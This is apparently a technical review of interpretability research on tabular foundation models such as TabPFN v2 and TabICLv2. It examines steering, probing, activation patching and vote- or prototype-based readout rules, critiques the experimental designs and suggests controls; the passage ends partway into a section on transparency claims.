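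The study's explanation is that TabPFN has no fixed direction to inject. Some language models condense the examples in a prompt into a task vector, and injecting that vector can make the model perform the task in a new prompt without examples. According to the study, TabPFN instead derives the task from each table through attention, so the information depends on the particular context rows. The failed search for a shared code for coefficients in TabPFN v2 fits this explanation.

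### Why the steering test could hardly succeed

The choice of contrast is a more immediate problem. Setting b to 0 changes the value of a column, but the rows still follow y = a·b + c. The vector δ therefore mostly captures the average difference in b. If b is symmetric around zero, positive and negative differences cancel, which would help explain why δ is so short.

Worse, no fixed vector could have passed the test if the goal was to restore the original labels as predictions for the b = 0 rows. Take two rows with a = 2 and c = 0, one with b = 1 and the other with b = −1. Their labels are 2 and −2. After b is set to 0, the rows are identical, so adding the same vector to both gives the same prediction. The best single prediction is 0, which an accurate model already makes without steering. One would therefore expect an improvement of 0.0% even if the model had a perfect direction for multiplication.

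The intervention may also have been too weak. If δ is 1/300 the length of a typical difference for one sample, then even at α = 10 the added vector is only 1/30 the length of that difference. Random vectors may have had no effect because every vector was too short. The experiment needed a positive control, such as a vector that reliably changes the prediction when added at the same layer.

Layer 0 is also an unlikely place to look. One row with a = 2, b = 2, c = 1 and y = 5 fits both a·b + c and a + b + c, so the model has to compare several rows to identify the operation. By the end of layer 0, it has had only one chance to compare them. In TabPFN v2, Gupta and colleagues could decode the product well only from the middle layers. The steering experiment used one layer, one task and one way of calculating the vector, and Gupta, Mandal and colleagues call its findings preliminary.

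A fairer contrast would keep a, b and c the same and change only the labels of the context rows, from a + b + c to a·b + c. For a query row with a = 3, b = 4 and c = 1, steering towards multiplication should raise the prediction from 8 to 13. For a row with a = 0.5, b = 4 and c = 1, the same vector should lower it from 5.5 to 3. A vector that merely raises all predictions would fail the second test. The experimenter would have to repeat both tests at each layer, for both context and query rows, and on tables not used to calculate the vector.

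### Can a pure in-context learner have a task vector?

The study's partly architectural explanation is that a model that learns only from context has no stable task vector. Experiments on smaller networks count against this as a general rule. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on tasks such as y = w·x, with a new w for each prompt. They then inserted an activation from a run with examples into a run with only a query. In a three-layer network, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions, so the activation carried usable information about w. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), a small transformer trained on several families of sparse regression problems also came to represent the families separately.

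But the vectors that Yang and colleagues found were fragile. They were clearest at the second of three layers, and they disappeared when an extra token separated each input from its label. In deeper networks, the information spread over several layers, and with eight layers the inserted activation was almost useless. Adding a training objective that rewarded a usable task vector restored its effect. TabPFN-2.5 has 18 layers and was trained without such an objective, so it may well lack a compact task vector. If so, depth and training would be as plausible a reason as in-context learning itself.

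Other changes to activations do transfer to new rows within a table. In *Closing the Context Gap*, Zeldes (2026) ran TabPFN-3 with part of the available context and trained a linear map to move its last-layer activations towards those from a full-context run. With 10% of the context rows, the map recovered a median of 48.3% of the lost performance across 38 datasets. Zeldes concludes that the representations are "readily steerable".

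His correction has the form Wh + b, where h is the row's current activation, so different rows receive different corrections, whereas contrastive steering adds the same vector to every row. He also fits W and b separately for each dataset, so the result doesn't show that any direction keeps its meaning across tables. Refitting the correction with only the constant b would show how much of the gain a single vector can achieve within one table. Applying that vector to other tables would test whether it is specific to the context, as it should be if Gupta, Mandal and colleagues are right.

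## Tasks whose best solution is known

Researchers who probed TabPFN v2 for coefficients or causal graphs had to guess which quantities the network might encode. Another strategy is to choose a task whose best predictor has a known formula. The formula contains the quantities a model must compute if it follows that predictor, so experimenters know what to look for and change.

*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (Chaudhry and Gadkari, 2026) applied this strategy outside tables by training transformers to choose between two statistical hypotheses. The best decision depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The transformers approximated the best summary of their examples up to a monotonic transformation. For instance, a network could encode the logarithm of the ratio and make the same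 decisions, but a linear probe for the ratio itself might score badly. Experimenters therefore have to allow for different encodings of the same quantity, even when they know the formula.

### A rotated boundary in two columns

Aßmann applied the strategy to ConTextTab in a study for an ICML 2026 workshop. The study's abstract gives the main findings but few experimental details. ConTextTab has one token per cell, so an experimenter can follow each column separately. *ConTextTab* (Spinaci, Polewczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model also differs from TabPFN v2 in training on 2.18 million real tables and receiving the column names.

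In the Rotated Linear Threshold task, each row is a point in the plane and a straight line separates the two classes. An angle α gives the direction at right angles to the line, n = (cos α, sin α), and a threshold θ gives the line's position. A point x belongs to class 1 if

x·n = x₁ cos α + x₂ sin α > θ.

If α = 30° and θ = 0.5, then n = (0.866, 0.5). The point (1, −0.5) has a projection of 0.866 − 0.25 = 0.616 onto n, which is above θ, so its label is 1. If the boundary rotates to α = 120°, n becomes (−0.5, 0.866) and the same point's projection is −0.933, so its label is 0.

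This rule is optimal if α and θ are known. ConTextTab has to infer them from the context rows, and several boundaries may fit. With noise-free labels, the Bayesian prediction is then the probability, over all the boundaries that still fit, that the query point is in class 1. Aßmann instead describes ConTextTab's output as a plug-in classifier, which inserts a single estimate of the boundary into the formula:

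LD(x) ≈ f(x·n̂ − θ̂).

LD is presumably the difference between the scores for the two classes, and n̂ and θ̂ are the estimates.

The plug-in and Bayesian predictions can differ. Suppose θ is 0.5 and the angles 20°, 30° and 40° are equally likely. The point (1, −0.5) has projections of 0.769, 0.616 and 0.445, so its Bayesian probability of being in class 1 is 2/3. The point (0.533, 0.308) has projections of 0.606, 0.616 and 0.606, so its probability is 1. A plug-in classifier that uses 30° gives both points the same score. Testing ConTextTab on such pairs would show which method describes it better. With many context rows, the remaining boundaries lie close together and the two predictions become nearly the same.

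### Extracting the direction and projecting onto it

Aßmann reports that row attention extracts n̂ and θ̂ in a single step in the first layer, and that all twelve attention heads are needed. Column attention then gradually projects the query point onto the estimated direction. The last three of the twelve layers carry 0.588 of the "causal weight", compared with 0.25 if it were spread evenly. The exact share depends on how Aßmann normalised the patching scores.

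The result makes most sense if "row attention" mixes information across rows and "column attention" mixes it across the columns of one row, as *TabSwift* (2026) defines the terms. If so, the architecture partly determines what each kind of attention does. Only row attention can bring information about the boundary from the context rows to the query row, and only column attention can combine the query's x₁ with its x₂, so any version of ConTextTab that solves the task must use both.

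Simple averaging makes it plausible that one early step is enough to estimate the boundary, though the architecture doesn't guarantee it. Suppose θ is 0, both columns are independent standard normal variables, and the labels are coded as 1 and −1. Over many rows, the average of label × x₁ approaches 0.80 cos α, and the average of label × x₂ approaches 0.80 sin α. For α = 30°, the averages are 0.69 and 0.40, and their ratio gives the angle. Attention across rows can compute these averages once each cell has received its row's label. Spinaci and colleagues list attention across columns first when they describe a layer. If it also runs first, the cells receive their labels before attention across rows runs.

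Finding the extraction in the first layer also doesn't mean that this layer has specialised weights. By default, ConTextTab's layers all share one set of weights, which reduces trainable parameters from 172 million to 16 million. If Aßmann used the default version, the heads that extract the boundary in the first layer are also present in the other eleven. The result would then show when the network extracts the boundary, but not that a particular part of its weights is responsible.

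### Why the position of the normalisation matters

Aßmann patched activations only at the boundaries between steps because ConTextTab normalises each token after adding a step's output to it. Every contribution to the token therefore affects the scale of all the others. In a network that normalises only the input to each step, a token is a plain sum of contributions, so replacing one leaves the others unchanged.

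Suppose a token has the values (1, −1, 1, −1) and the next step adds nothing. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalisation leaves the token unchanged. If a patch makes the step add (2, −2, 0, 0), the sum is (3, −3, 1, −1), with a standard deviation of 2.24. After normalisation, the token is (1.34, −1.34, 0.45, −0.45). The last two values have shrunk in magnitude by more than half, although the patch added nothing to them.

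To isolate a contribution within a step, the experimenter must therefore either recalculate the normalisation scale or fix it at its value in one of the runs. Patching the whole token after normalisation avoids this choice, because the next step receives exactly the vector that another run produced. However, the patch replaces everything in the token, including information from earlier layers. Aßmann's finding about individual heads must come from interventions inside a step, where removing one head also rescales what the others contributed.

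### When only some columns matter

In *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model must work out which columns are relevant. They first added seven irrelevant columns for every original column in 42 real datasets. The median R² fell by 0.0014 for TabPFN v2, but by 0.0713 for TabDPT, a model that represents each row as a single token from the start. The two models also differ in training data, so Zhao and colleagues built a simpler task on which they could train different designs in the same way.

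Each table has d uncorrelated columns, scaled so that the squares in each column add up to the number of rows n. The label is a weighted sum of k columns plus noise, and the other d − k columns have no effect. The model does not know which columns matter. For each column, it can calculate the least-squares coefficient

cⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ / n.

The best estimate of the column's true coefficient is then

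ηⱼ = λ qⱼ cⱼ,

where qⱼ is the probability, given the context rows, that column j matters, and λ is a factor slightly below 1 that allows for noise. If exactly one column matters, the probabilities are

qⱼ = exp(θcⱼ²) / Σᵣ exp(θcᵣ²).

In this formula, θ is a constant that grows with the number of rows. With 90 context rows and the coefficient and noise variances that Zhao and colleagues chose (1 and 2.25), θ is 19.5 and λ is 0.976. For a table with three columns, the calculation might look like this:

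| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares coefficient c | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Probability q that the column matters | 0.975 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Best estimate if one column matters | 0.476 | 0.003 | −0.001 |
| Best estimate if all three matter | 0.465 | 0.186 | −0.093 |

If all columns matter, the best method shrinks every coefficient by the same factor. If only one matters, the best method must compare the columns and shrink the coefficients of the weaker ones almost to zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that no fixed weighted sum of the context labels can do this optimally, because the weights must depend on the labels.

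They then trained small networks of two designs on tables from this generator. One kept a token for each cell and alternated between attention across columns and across rows, as TabPFN v2 does. The other used one token per row. When only one of 20 columns mattered, the squared error of the coefficients, divided by the squared size of the best estimates, was 0.060 for the cell-based network and 0.685 for the row-based one. When all the columns mattered, the two performed almost equally well. The cell-based network therefore comes close to the best method in the hard case, and its internals can serve as a reference for TabPFN v2.

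### Weakening one column's messages

In the attention step that mixes columns, the message from one token to another is the first token's value vector multiplied by the attention weight. Zhao and colleagues reduced all messages from one column by 10% in one layer, either in the context rows or in the query rows, and let the rest of the network run normally. Before and after the change, they fitted a linear regression to the network's predictions for 1,000 query points. The slopes show how strongly the prediction depends on each column.

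Suppose the slope for column 1 falls from 0.476 to 0.450. Dividing this drop of 0.026 by the 10% reduction gives a response of 0.26. If the responses for the other two columns are 0.01 and 0.02, column 1 accounts for 0.26/0.29, or 90%, of the total response. Zhao and colleagues call this share specificity. Their second measure, sensitivity, is a column's response divided by its least-squares coefficient, here 0.26/0.5 = 0.52.

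The comparison between TabPFN v2 and the cell-based network trained on the matching generator used the same 128 tables, each with ten columns, one relevant. TabPFN v2 combines two columns in each token, so its results apply to pairs of columns. The results table shows the effects of weakening messages in the last layer.

| | Matching network | TabPFN v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in query rows: relevant source compared with irrelevant | 5.1 times | 2.3 times |
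| Sensitivity for the relevant source: query rows compared with context rows | 15.5 times | 8.9 times |
| Tables in which weakening the relevant source's query messages shifted its slope towards the sign of the least-squares coefficient (upwards if c is positive) | 56 of 128 | 1 of 128 |

In both networks, relevant sources also had higher specificity than irrelevant ones in every layer. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks send information about relevant columns along separate, task-dependent routes. They don't claim to have found where the networks compute which columns are relevant.

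Part of this pattern would appear in any accurate network of this design. A query row's value for column 1 starts out only in that column's token, so it can reach the answer token only through messages that begin there. Weakening those messages should mainly change the slope for column 1. If the network's answer already doesn't depend on column 2, weakening messages from that column's token should have little effect, regardless of how the network excludes it. The large effects in the last layer are also unsurprising because no later layer can compensate.

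The experiment also doesn't control for message size. If relevant columns send longer vectors, a 10% cut removes more from them than from the others. Removing an equal amount from every column would show how much of the difference in sensitivity depends on vector length. Zhao and colleagues note that this control is missing and that the interventions haven't been repeated on networks trained from other random initializations.

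In the last layer of TabPFN v2, weakening query messages from the relevant pair increased the error relative to the known best prediction, but weakening messages from irrelevant pairs reduced it. A network that followed the formula exactly couldn't improve this way, so TabPFN v2 apparently gives irrelevant columns more weight than the formula does. This isn't necessarily a fault, because its training tables were much more varied and weren't limited to cases where exactly one column matters.

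### What a known formula adds

When the formula for the best solution is known, an experimenter can check how close a model's predictions are to the optimum before looking inside it. When only one column matters, the best estimate is also easy to tell apart from the least-squares coefficient. For column 2 in the example, the best estimate is 0.003 and the least-squares coefficient is 0.2.

Tasks with a known best solution tend to be very simple. Both studies used linear rules, and Zhao and colleagues also made the columns uncorrelated and fixed the number of relevant ones. If two columns are correlated, either can partly stand in for the other, and a separate weight for each column no longer describes the best method. Also, neither pre-trained model was trained specifically for its test task. ConTextTab learned from real tables, so it may solve the rotated-boundary task with a general method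 that only approximates the best one.

### Different methods with the same output

Even a perfect match with the optimal output leaves the internal method open. Zhao and colleagues show that a network can compute the best coefficient in two ways:

λqc = λc − λ(1 − q)c.

For column 2 in the example, a network could produce 0.003 directly, or start with 0.195 and subtract a correction of 0.192. Weakening the direct output by 10% would leave the coefficient at about 0.003, while weakening the correction by 10% would raise it to 0.022. The 56 tables in which weaker messages strengthened the slope therefore don't show that the matching network departs from the best method.

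If the messages contained only direct contributions, the sensitivity in the example would be 0.95 for column 1 and 0.016 for column 2, a ratio of about 60. If they contained only corrections, it would be 0.02 for column 1 and 0.96 for column 2. The measured ratios of 5.1 and 2.3 are above 1, as they would be with only direct contributions, but they are much smaller than 60, so neither simple version seems to describe the networks fully.

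Changing the test data can sometimes separate two methods. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?* tests six models in settings where following a rule and interpolating between examples lead to different predictions. But when every column matters in the task by Zhao and colleagues, the best prediction is

x·(λc) = (λ/n) Σᵢ (x·xᵢ) yᵢ.

The network could estimate coefficients and multiply them by the query's values (left side), or add up the context labels, weighted by each row's similarity to the query (right side). Both methods give the same prediction for every query, so no test of the predictions alone can show which one the network uses.

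An intervention could test whether the network uses a stored coefficient or the individual labels. Suppose a table has one column and two context rows, with x = 1 and x = −1 and labels of 0.6 and −0.4. Ignoring λ, the coefficient is (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5, and the prediction for x = 2 is 1. A second table with the same x-values and labels of 0.9 and −0.1 has the same coefficient. The experimenter copies the activations of the first context row from the second table into the first, at a layer where the coefficient should already be available. If the network uses a stored coefficient, the prediction should stay at 1. If it still uses the individual labels, the prediction should rise to 2 × (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 1.3.

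## Voting and prototype rules in three models

In May 2026, Biloš and colleagues looked for simple rules, based on similarity between rows, that reproduce the predictions of TabPFN v2, TabICLv2 and Mitra on 49 classification datasets. The three models are almost equally accurate but, according to the study, differ in their readout, the step that turns the last useful representations into a prediction. TabPFN v2 behaves as if it took a weighted vote among the context rows, and so does Mitra, though less exactly. TabICLv2 behaves as if it assigned the query row to the class with the nearest average.

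### The two rules applied to five patients

The voting rule for TabPFN v2 uses the attention weights that a query row gives to the context rows at layer 9. It estimates the probability of class c as

p̂(c) = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵢ αᵢₕ 1[yᵢ = c].

Here αᵢₕ is the weight on context row i in head h, H is the number of heads (six), and 1[yᵢ = c] is 1 if row i has label c and 0 otherwise. For each class, the rule adds up the weights of all rows with that label and averages the total over the heads.

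The prototype rule for TabICLv2 uses the activations after the last layer. For each class, it averages the activations of the context rows with that label to get a prototype μ_c. It then computes

p̂(c) = exp(−‖h − μ_c‖) / Σₖ exp(−‖h − μₖ‖),

where h is the query row's activation. The class with the nearest prototype gets the highest probability.

Suppose there are five context patients, each activation is a single number, and attention weights are proportional to exp(−distance). The two rules belong to different models, but applying both to the same numbers makes them easy to compare.

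| Context patient | Activation | Weight for query A (activation 10) | Weight for query B (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 1 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Sick | 9 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Sick | 11 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Healthy | 4 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Healthy | 6 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The prototypes are (1 + 9 + 11)/3 = 7 for sick and (4 + 6)/2 = 5 for healthy. For query A, the vote gives sick a probability of 0.98, and the sick prototype is also nearer (distance 3 versus 5). For query B, the vote gives sick a probability of 0.70, but the healthy prototype is nearer (distance 3 versus 5). The rules disagree on query B because the sick patients form two groups whose average lies in the gap between them. A network that classifies well by prototypes must therefore bring such groups together in its earlier layers.

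### Four criteria for a faithful rule

Biloš and colleagues call a rule faithful if it meets four criteria:

1. Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. Its predicted classes match the model's with a Cohen's κ of at least 0.8.
4. It still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names.

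Cohen's κ corrects agreement for chance and is calculated as (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). With two equally common classes, chance agreement is 0.5, so κ is 0.8 when the rule and the model agree on 90% of rows.

The study reports that the vote meets the joint criterion on 40 of the 49 datasets for TabPFN v2, and that the prototype rule meets it on 43 for TabICLv2. However, according to an appendix, these counts cover only the correlation and accuracy criteria.

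The vote's average accuracy is 0.804, which is 5.0 points below TabPFN v2's and outside the 3-point limit. If 40 datasets lose at most 3 points each, the other nine must lose at least 14 on average. The vote therefore approximates the model closely on most datasets but very poorly on a few. Mitra's vote is 4.5 points below the model, which Biloš and colleagues acknowledge is outside their limit. The prototype rule is closer to its model, with an accuracy of 0.854 compared with 0.864 for TabICLv2.

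The vote matches TabPFN v2's probabilities less closely when there are many classes. The correlation averages 0.93 for two classes and 0.80 for ten, and is between 0.71 and 0.76 on several datasets of handwritten digits. The study suggests that feed-forward steps in the last three layers account for what the vote does not capture.

A rule's probabilities can correlate highly with a model's and still be very different. If a model gives two patients probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a rule gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the correlation is 1. Expected calibration error reveals this difference because it measures the gap between a predictor's confidence and its accuracy. The error is about 0.04 for both models, 0.20 for the vote and 0.46 for the prototypes. The rules often pick the right class, but their confidence doesn't match the models' confidence.

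A more serious problem is that TabPFN v2 and TabICLv2 agree with each other more often than either agrees with the rule proposed to explain it. The two models choose the same class for 93.4% of rows on average, while the vote agrees with TabPFN v2 on 87.4% and the prototype rule agrees with TabICLv2 on 92.2%. If output agreement were enough, TabICLv2 would explain TabPFN v2 better than the vote does, even though the study concludes that the two models work differently. The case for the rules therefore has to rest on interventions.

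### Making attention uniform

On all 49 datasets, TabPFN v2's attention across rows is most concentrated at layer 9. The average entropy there is 1.756, the same as an even split among about six rows (e^1.756 ≈ 5.8), compared with about 23 rows at the first layer. The reported average maximum weight of 0.925 can't be the largest weight for a typical query, because with 0.925 on one row and at most 1,600 context rows, the entropy could not exceed 0.82. The figure may be a maximum over queries or heads.

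To test whether this attention matters, Biloš and colleagues gave every context row the same weight at layer 9. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49. The voting rule predicts this drop well, because with equal weights every query receives the same vote and the most common class always wins. Always guessing that class scores 0.50. The match may be partly coincidence, though, because the paper elsewhere lists the 0.87 and 0.49 as averages over ten datasets, whereas the 0.50 covers all 49 datasets.

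Disabling the feed-forward step in a single block reduced accuracy to about 0.42, so the collapse is also not specific to attention at layer 9. A stricter test would check whether TabPFN v2 predicts the most common class for every row after the change, instead of comparing average accuracies.

This experiment also doesn't match the fourth criterion, because it destroys the attention at layer 9 instead of preserving only what the voting rule describes. A test that met the criterion would make attention uniform everywhere except at layer 9 and check whether the vote still matches the model. The experiment shows that layer 9 attention is necessary for the model's predictions, but not that voting is enough to produce them. Biloš and colleagues likewise describe the attention as necessary but not sufficient.

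The rule also simplifies by averaging the heads equally. On a credit-risk dataset, one head's vote had a correlation of 0.95 with TabPFN v2's prediction, while another's had a correlation of −0.43. The later layers could still use the second head by treating its votes for a class as evidence against that class, but the rule gives every head the same positive weight.

In TabICLv2, making attention uniform in only the last block lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and doing so in only the first block lowered it by 2.3. Making it uniform in all twelve blocks lowered accuracy from 0.862 to 0.572. The model therefore needs non-uniform attention somewhere in these blocks, but this result doesn't show whether it uses class averages.

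The researchers apply the prototype rule to TabICLv2's activations, but the model's architecture prevents it from applying the rule itself. The model computes its prediction from the query row's activation after the last block. No later step uses the context rows' activations from that block, so the model can't average them or compare the query with the averages. The rule probably works because the last block places rows of the same class close together, so the prototypes divide the space in much the same way as the model's fixed output stage.

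### Exchanging the rules

If the models use different readouts, a rule that works for one should fail on another. Biloš and colleagues applied each rule to the internal activations or attention of all three models. They also tried a newly trained linear readout and a vote among the five nearest context rows.

| Model | Own prediction | Attention vote | Five nearest rows | Prototypes | New linear readout |
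|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.547 | 0.523 | 0.617 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.859 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.769 | 0.776 |

The prototype rule loses 33 points on TabPFN v2, and the voting rule loses 40 points on TabICLv2. The study infers that each model's readout and earlier layers developed to suit each other.

Prototypes may instead fail on TabPFN v2 for the same reason early linear probes scored poorly, which is that only context rows include their own labels. An average over context rows can therefore lie far from the query rows, even if the query rows form clean groups by class.

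A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. When Biloš and colleagues used the layer with the best held-out accuracy for each dataset, instead of always using the last, the prototype rule's accuracy on TabPFN v2 fell from 0.523 to 0.305. Choosing the best layer should not lower accuracy this much unless the rows used to choose it differed from the query rows. The typical choice was layer 0, where held-out context rows would be easy to classify. A fairer test would compute the prototypes from labelled rows that the network processed as queries, the kind of rows Rezaei Balef and colleagues used to train their probes. The results for Mitra also fit the explanation, since Biloš and colleagues left its separate label slot out of their row averages and prototypes lost only 9 points.

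On TabICLv2, a vote among the five nearest rows and a linear readout both do slightly better than the prototype rule, which picks the class with the nearest average. All three give the same answer when the rows of each class form a tight group. The results are therefore good evidence that TabICLv2 groups rows by class, but not that it classifies them by their averages.

The vote fails differently on TabICLv2, where it did worse than random guessing on one dataset. That dataset has ten classes of handwritten digits, and the vote was right for 4.3% of rows, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Attention there must favour rows from the wrong classes. In a separate analysis, TabICLv2 gave rows of the same class less attention than their proximity would predict on 43 of 49 datasets. Its attention evidently contains information about class, but in a form that leads a simple vote to wrong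 answers.

In Mitra, the vote is almost equally accurate at layers 8, 9, 10 and 12, so layer 9 is not special. In a newer version of the model, the vote works best at the last layer.

### Failures the rules predict

A good description of a model should also predict where it will fail. Biloš and colleagues derived several such predictions and tested them on 24 datasets. In one test, they flipped the labels of the 15% of context rows that were most central, meaning close to many other rows. Many queries should attend to these rows, so the false labels should distort the vote. In another test, they replaced each column's values with ranks, which keeps the order but removes the distances. They expected this to disturb TabICLv2's prototypes.

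Wrong labels and distorted columns can hurt any classifier, so they trained XGBoost and an ordinary neural network from scratch on the same altered data. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and includes a cube-root transformation as a milder distortion.

| Change | TabPFN v2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels at central rows | −3.9 | −3.3 | −2.8 | −4.8 | −2.8 |
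| Ranks instead of values | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 | −7.6 | −4.3 |
| Cube roots instead of values | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −4.8 |

The study compares the foundation models mainly with the neural network and attributes their larger losses to their readouts. XGBoost's result undermines this conclusion, because XGBoost uses neither attention nor prototypes but lost more than either TabPFN v2 or TabICLv2 when the central labels were wrong. The comparison with the neural network is also weak for this test, because the 95% intervals overlap heavily (a loss of 2.2 to 5.7 points for TabPFN v2 and 1.6 to 4.0 for the network).

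XGBoost's drop in performance with ranks is suspicious. A decision tree depends only on the order of values, so ranks should barely affect it, just as cube roots had no effect. The ranking procedure must have changed more than the distances between values. Ranking the context and query rows separately could explain the drop, because the same age might then have a different rank in each set.

Ranking also handles repeated values badly because the study breaks ties by row number. In a yes-no column with 500 0s and 500 1s, the 0s receive ranks 1 to 500 and the 1s receive ranks 501 to 1,000, so the last 0 is closer to the first 1 than to most other 0s. On 16 datasets with categorical columns, TabPFN v2 lost 17.2 points and TabICLv2 lost 21.0. XGBoost lost about 14 on such datasets, even with software settings designed for categories. Mitra avoids most of this loss because it converts columns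 to quantiles at the start, which has little to do with its readout.

The predictions also don't distinguish the two rules, since each change hurts TabPFN v2 and TabICLv2 by similar amounts. Flipping one well-chosen label would be a better test. For query B in the example, flipping the label of the patient with weight 0.70 changes the vote from 70% sick to almost entirely healthy. The prototypes move to 10 for sick and 3.7 for healthy, but the prototype rule still predicts healthy. In a real network, flipping a label also changes the activations, so the experimenter would compare the effect with that of flipping the label of a row that is just as similar to the query but receives little attention.

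### Regression

The voting rule can also predict numbers by taking a weighted average of the context labels. On nine of ten regression datasets, this average correlates with TabPFN v2's predictions at 0.80 to 0.97. The exception is a dataset on forest fires, whose labels the model itself can't predict.

The intervention gives less support to the voting explanation. If the model predicted only by a vote at layer 9, uniform attention there would weight every context row equally, so every query would get the same weighted average and R² would fall to about 0. It stayed at 0.585, so much of the information about each query must reach the prediction by another route.

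The study found no simple rule that matched TabICLv2's regression predictions. An attention-based vote correlated with the model's predictions at 0.73 at most, at any layer. Averaging the labels of the ten nearest rows in the final representation raised the correlation to 0.87, but its R² was only 0.57, compared with 0.805 for the model. Linear readouts of the final representation failed completely.

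A weighted average also can't exceed the largest label in the context. *TabularMath* (2026) tests tabular foundation models on tables generated by exact rules, including rows whose answers are larger than any in the training data. It attributes their failure on these tasks to their inductive bias (the kinds of solution they favour), not to a lack of information in the table. A model that votes would fail this way, but so would many other methods that interpolate between examples.

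### Do the rules describe computation?

Biloš and colleagues present their rules as simple descriptions of each model's behaviour that experiments could refute, "not claims about internal computation". But elsewhere they say that identifying the readout reveals "what each model actually computes", and they use the rules to locate critical parts of the network. These are different claims, and the evidence for them differs between the two rules.

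The prototype rule can only describe TabICLv2's behaviour, because the model has no step that could use the averages. The vote is closer to a real computation. TabPFN v2 uses the vote's weights at layer 9, and removing the differences between them ruins classification. However, the model multiplies these weights by value vectors, not by labels. For the model to be literally voting, the value vectors would have to carry the labels, and the later layers would have to turn their weighted sum into the prediction.

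An experimenter could test this by swapping the value vectors of two context rows while keeping the attention weights fixed. If the value vectors carry the labels, then for query B, swapping the vectors of the sick patient with weight 0.70 and the healthy patient with weight 0.26 should lower the probability of sickness from about 0.70 to 0.26. Swapping the vectors of two sick patients should change little, and a large change would mean that the vectors carry more than labels. The study doesn't report such a test.

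### Is a learned similarity an interpretable feature?

Even if TabPFN v2 does vote, its attention weights don't show what made two patients similar, and neither do those in TabPFN-3's output stage. Biloš and colleagues tried to predict TabPFN v2's weights at layer 9 from distances between rows. Distance in the original columns explained 22% of the variation in the weights on average, and distance between the activations at layer 8 explained 48%. A combination of four distance measures explained 60%.

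The improvement from 22% to 48% means that the earlier layers have changed which rows count as close. But saying that two patients are similar because their activations are similar doesn't explain why the activations are similar. TabPFN v2 also doesn't simply pick the nearest rows in its own representation. The five nearest rows in the original columns give the same answer as the model 81% of the time, but with activations from layer 9, agreement is 56% in one of the study's tables and 77% in another.

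A learned similarity may contain the kind of quantity that probes look for. Suppose the label depends on the product a·b, and the query row has a = 2 and b = 3. One context row has a = 1 and b = 6, so its product is also 6, and another has a = 2 and b = 2, with a product of 4. The second row is closer in the original columns (distance 1 compared with 3.2), but a good similarity for this task would favour the first. The network could then vote correctly, but only by taking the products into account when it compares rows. Evidence that the network votes would therefore not settle whether it represents products internally.

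Controlled tables could show what the similarity depends on. An experimenter could vary a and b in one context row while keeping their product at 6, then change the product while moving the row the same distance. If the attention weight stayed constant in the first case and changed in the second, "has a similar product" would be a meaningful description of the similarity. If no such description worked, the network would still use the similarity, but a person could not recognise what it measures. *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning* builds the vote into the architecture by making every prediction a weighted average of training labels. This doesn't solve the problem, because the weights still come from a learned representation.

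### Rules or memorised examples?

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?* approaches the same question through behaviour. Its tests distinguish rule-following from interpolation in six models, with varying numbers of training samples. "Memorising" here means relying on the rows in the context. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler instead study whether models have stored data in their weights.

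A simple setting of this kind, not taken from the study, has two yes-no columns and a label that equals the first column. The context contains only three combinations:

| First column | Second column | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The query row has 1 in both columns, and the rule gives it the label 1. For a model that interpolates and treats both columns alike, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally close to the query but have different labels, so the model gives a probability of about 0.5.

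The study finds that models with similar accuracy can generalise in substantially different ways, which agrees with Biloš and colleagues' conclusion that equally accurate models can have different readouts. It also finds a common trend across layers, from example-based behaviour in early layers to more rule-based behaviour in deeper ones. This trend seems harder to reconcile with the work of Biloš and colleagues, who find TabPFN v2's vote among examples at a late layer.

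The two results are compatible if the learned similarity that weights the votes reflects the rule. In the example, a similarity that ignores the second column treats the query as identical to the row (1, 0). Nearly all the weight then goes to that row, and the vote returns 1, as the rule does. A model can therefore behave as if it followed a rule even though its last important step combines the labels of examples.

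It would help tell these possibilities apart to let the early layers run normally, then block the query row's attention to the row (1, 0) from layer 9 onwards. The network should still predict 1 if it had already stored the rule or its answer in the query row's tokens. If it still depended on a vote, only the two rows labelled 0 could still vote, and its prediction should fall towards 0.

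## What the findings mean for transparency claims

Gupta and colleagues decode coefficients and intermediate products from TabPFN v2 and conclude that the model encodes interpretable information. They write that this "moves us closer to making their decision processes more transparent and trustworthy". They want transparency for trust, debugging and regulatory compliance.

A refused loan shows what the claim would require. Suppose a bank gives TabPFN v2 a table of 1,000 past customers, with a label for whether each one defaulted. For a new applicant, the model predicts a 0.60 probability of default. The bank refuses anyone above 0.40, so it turns the applicant down. Decoded quantities make this refusal more transparent and trustworthy only if four things are true:

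1. The network encodes quantities that a person would recognise, such as the effect of debt on the risk of default.
2. The prediction depends on these quantities.
3. Someone can read them for this applicant and this table.
4. Knowing them helps someone judge the refusal.

### From an encoded quantity to a refused loan

Most of the existing evidence concerns encoding, and Gupta and colleagues did not test whether predictions depend on the quantities they decoded.

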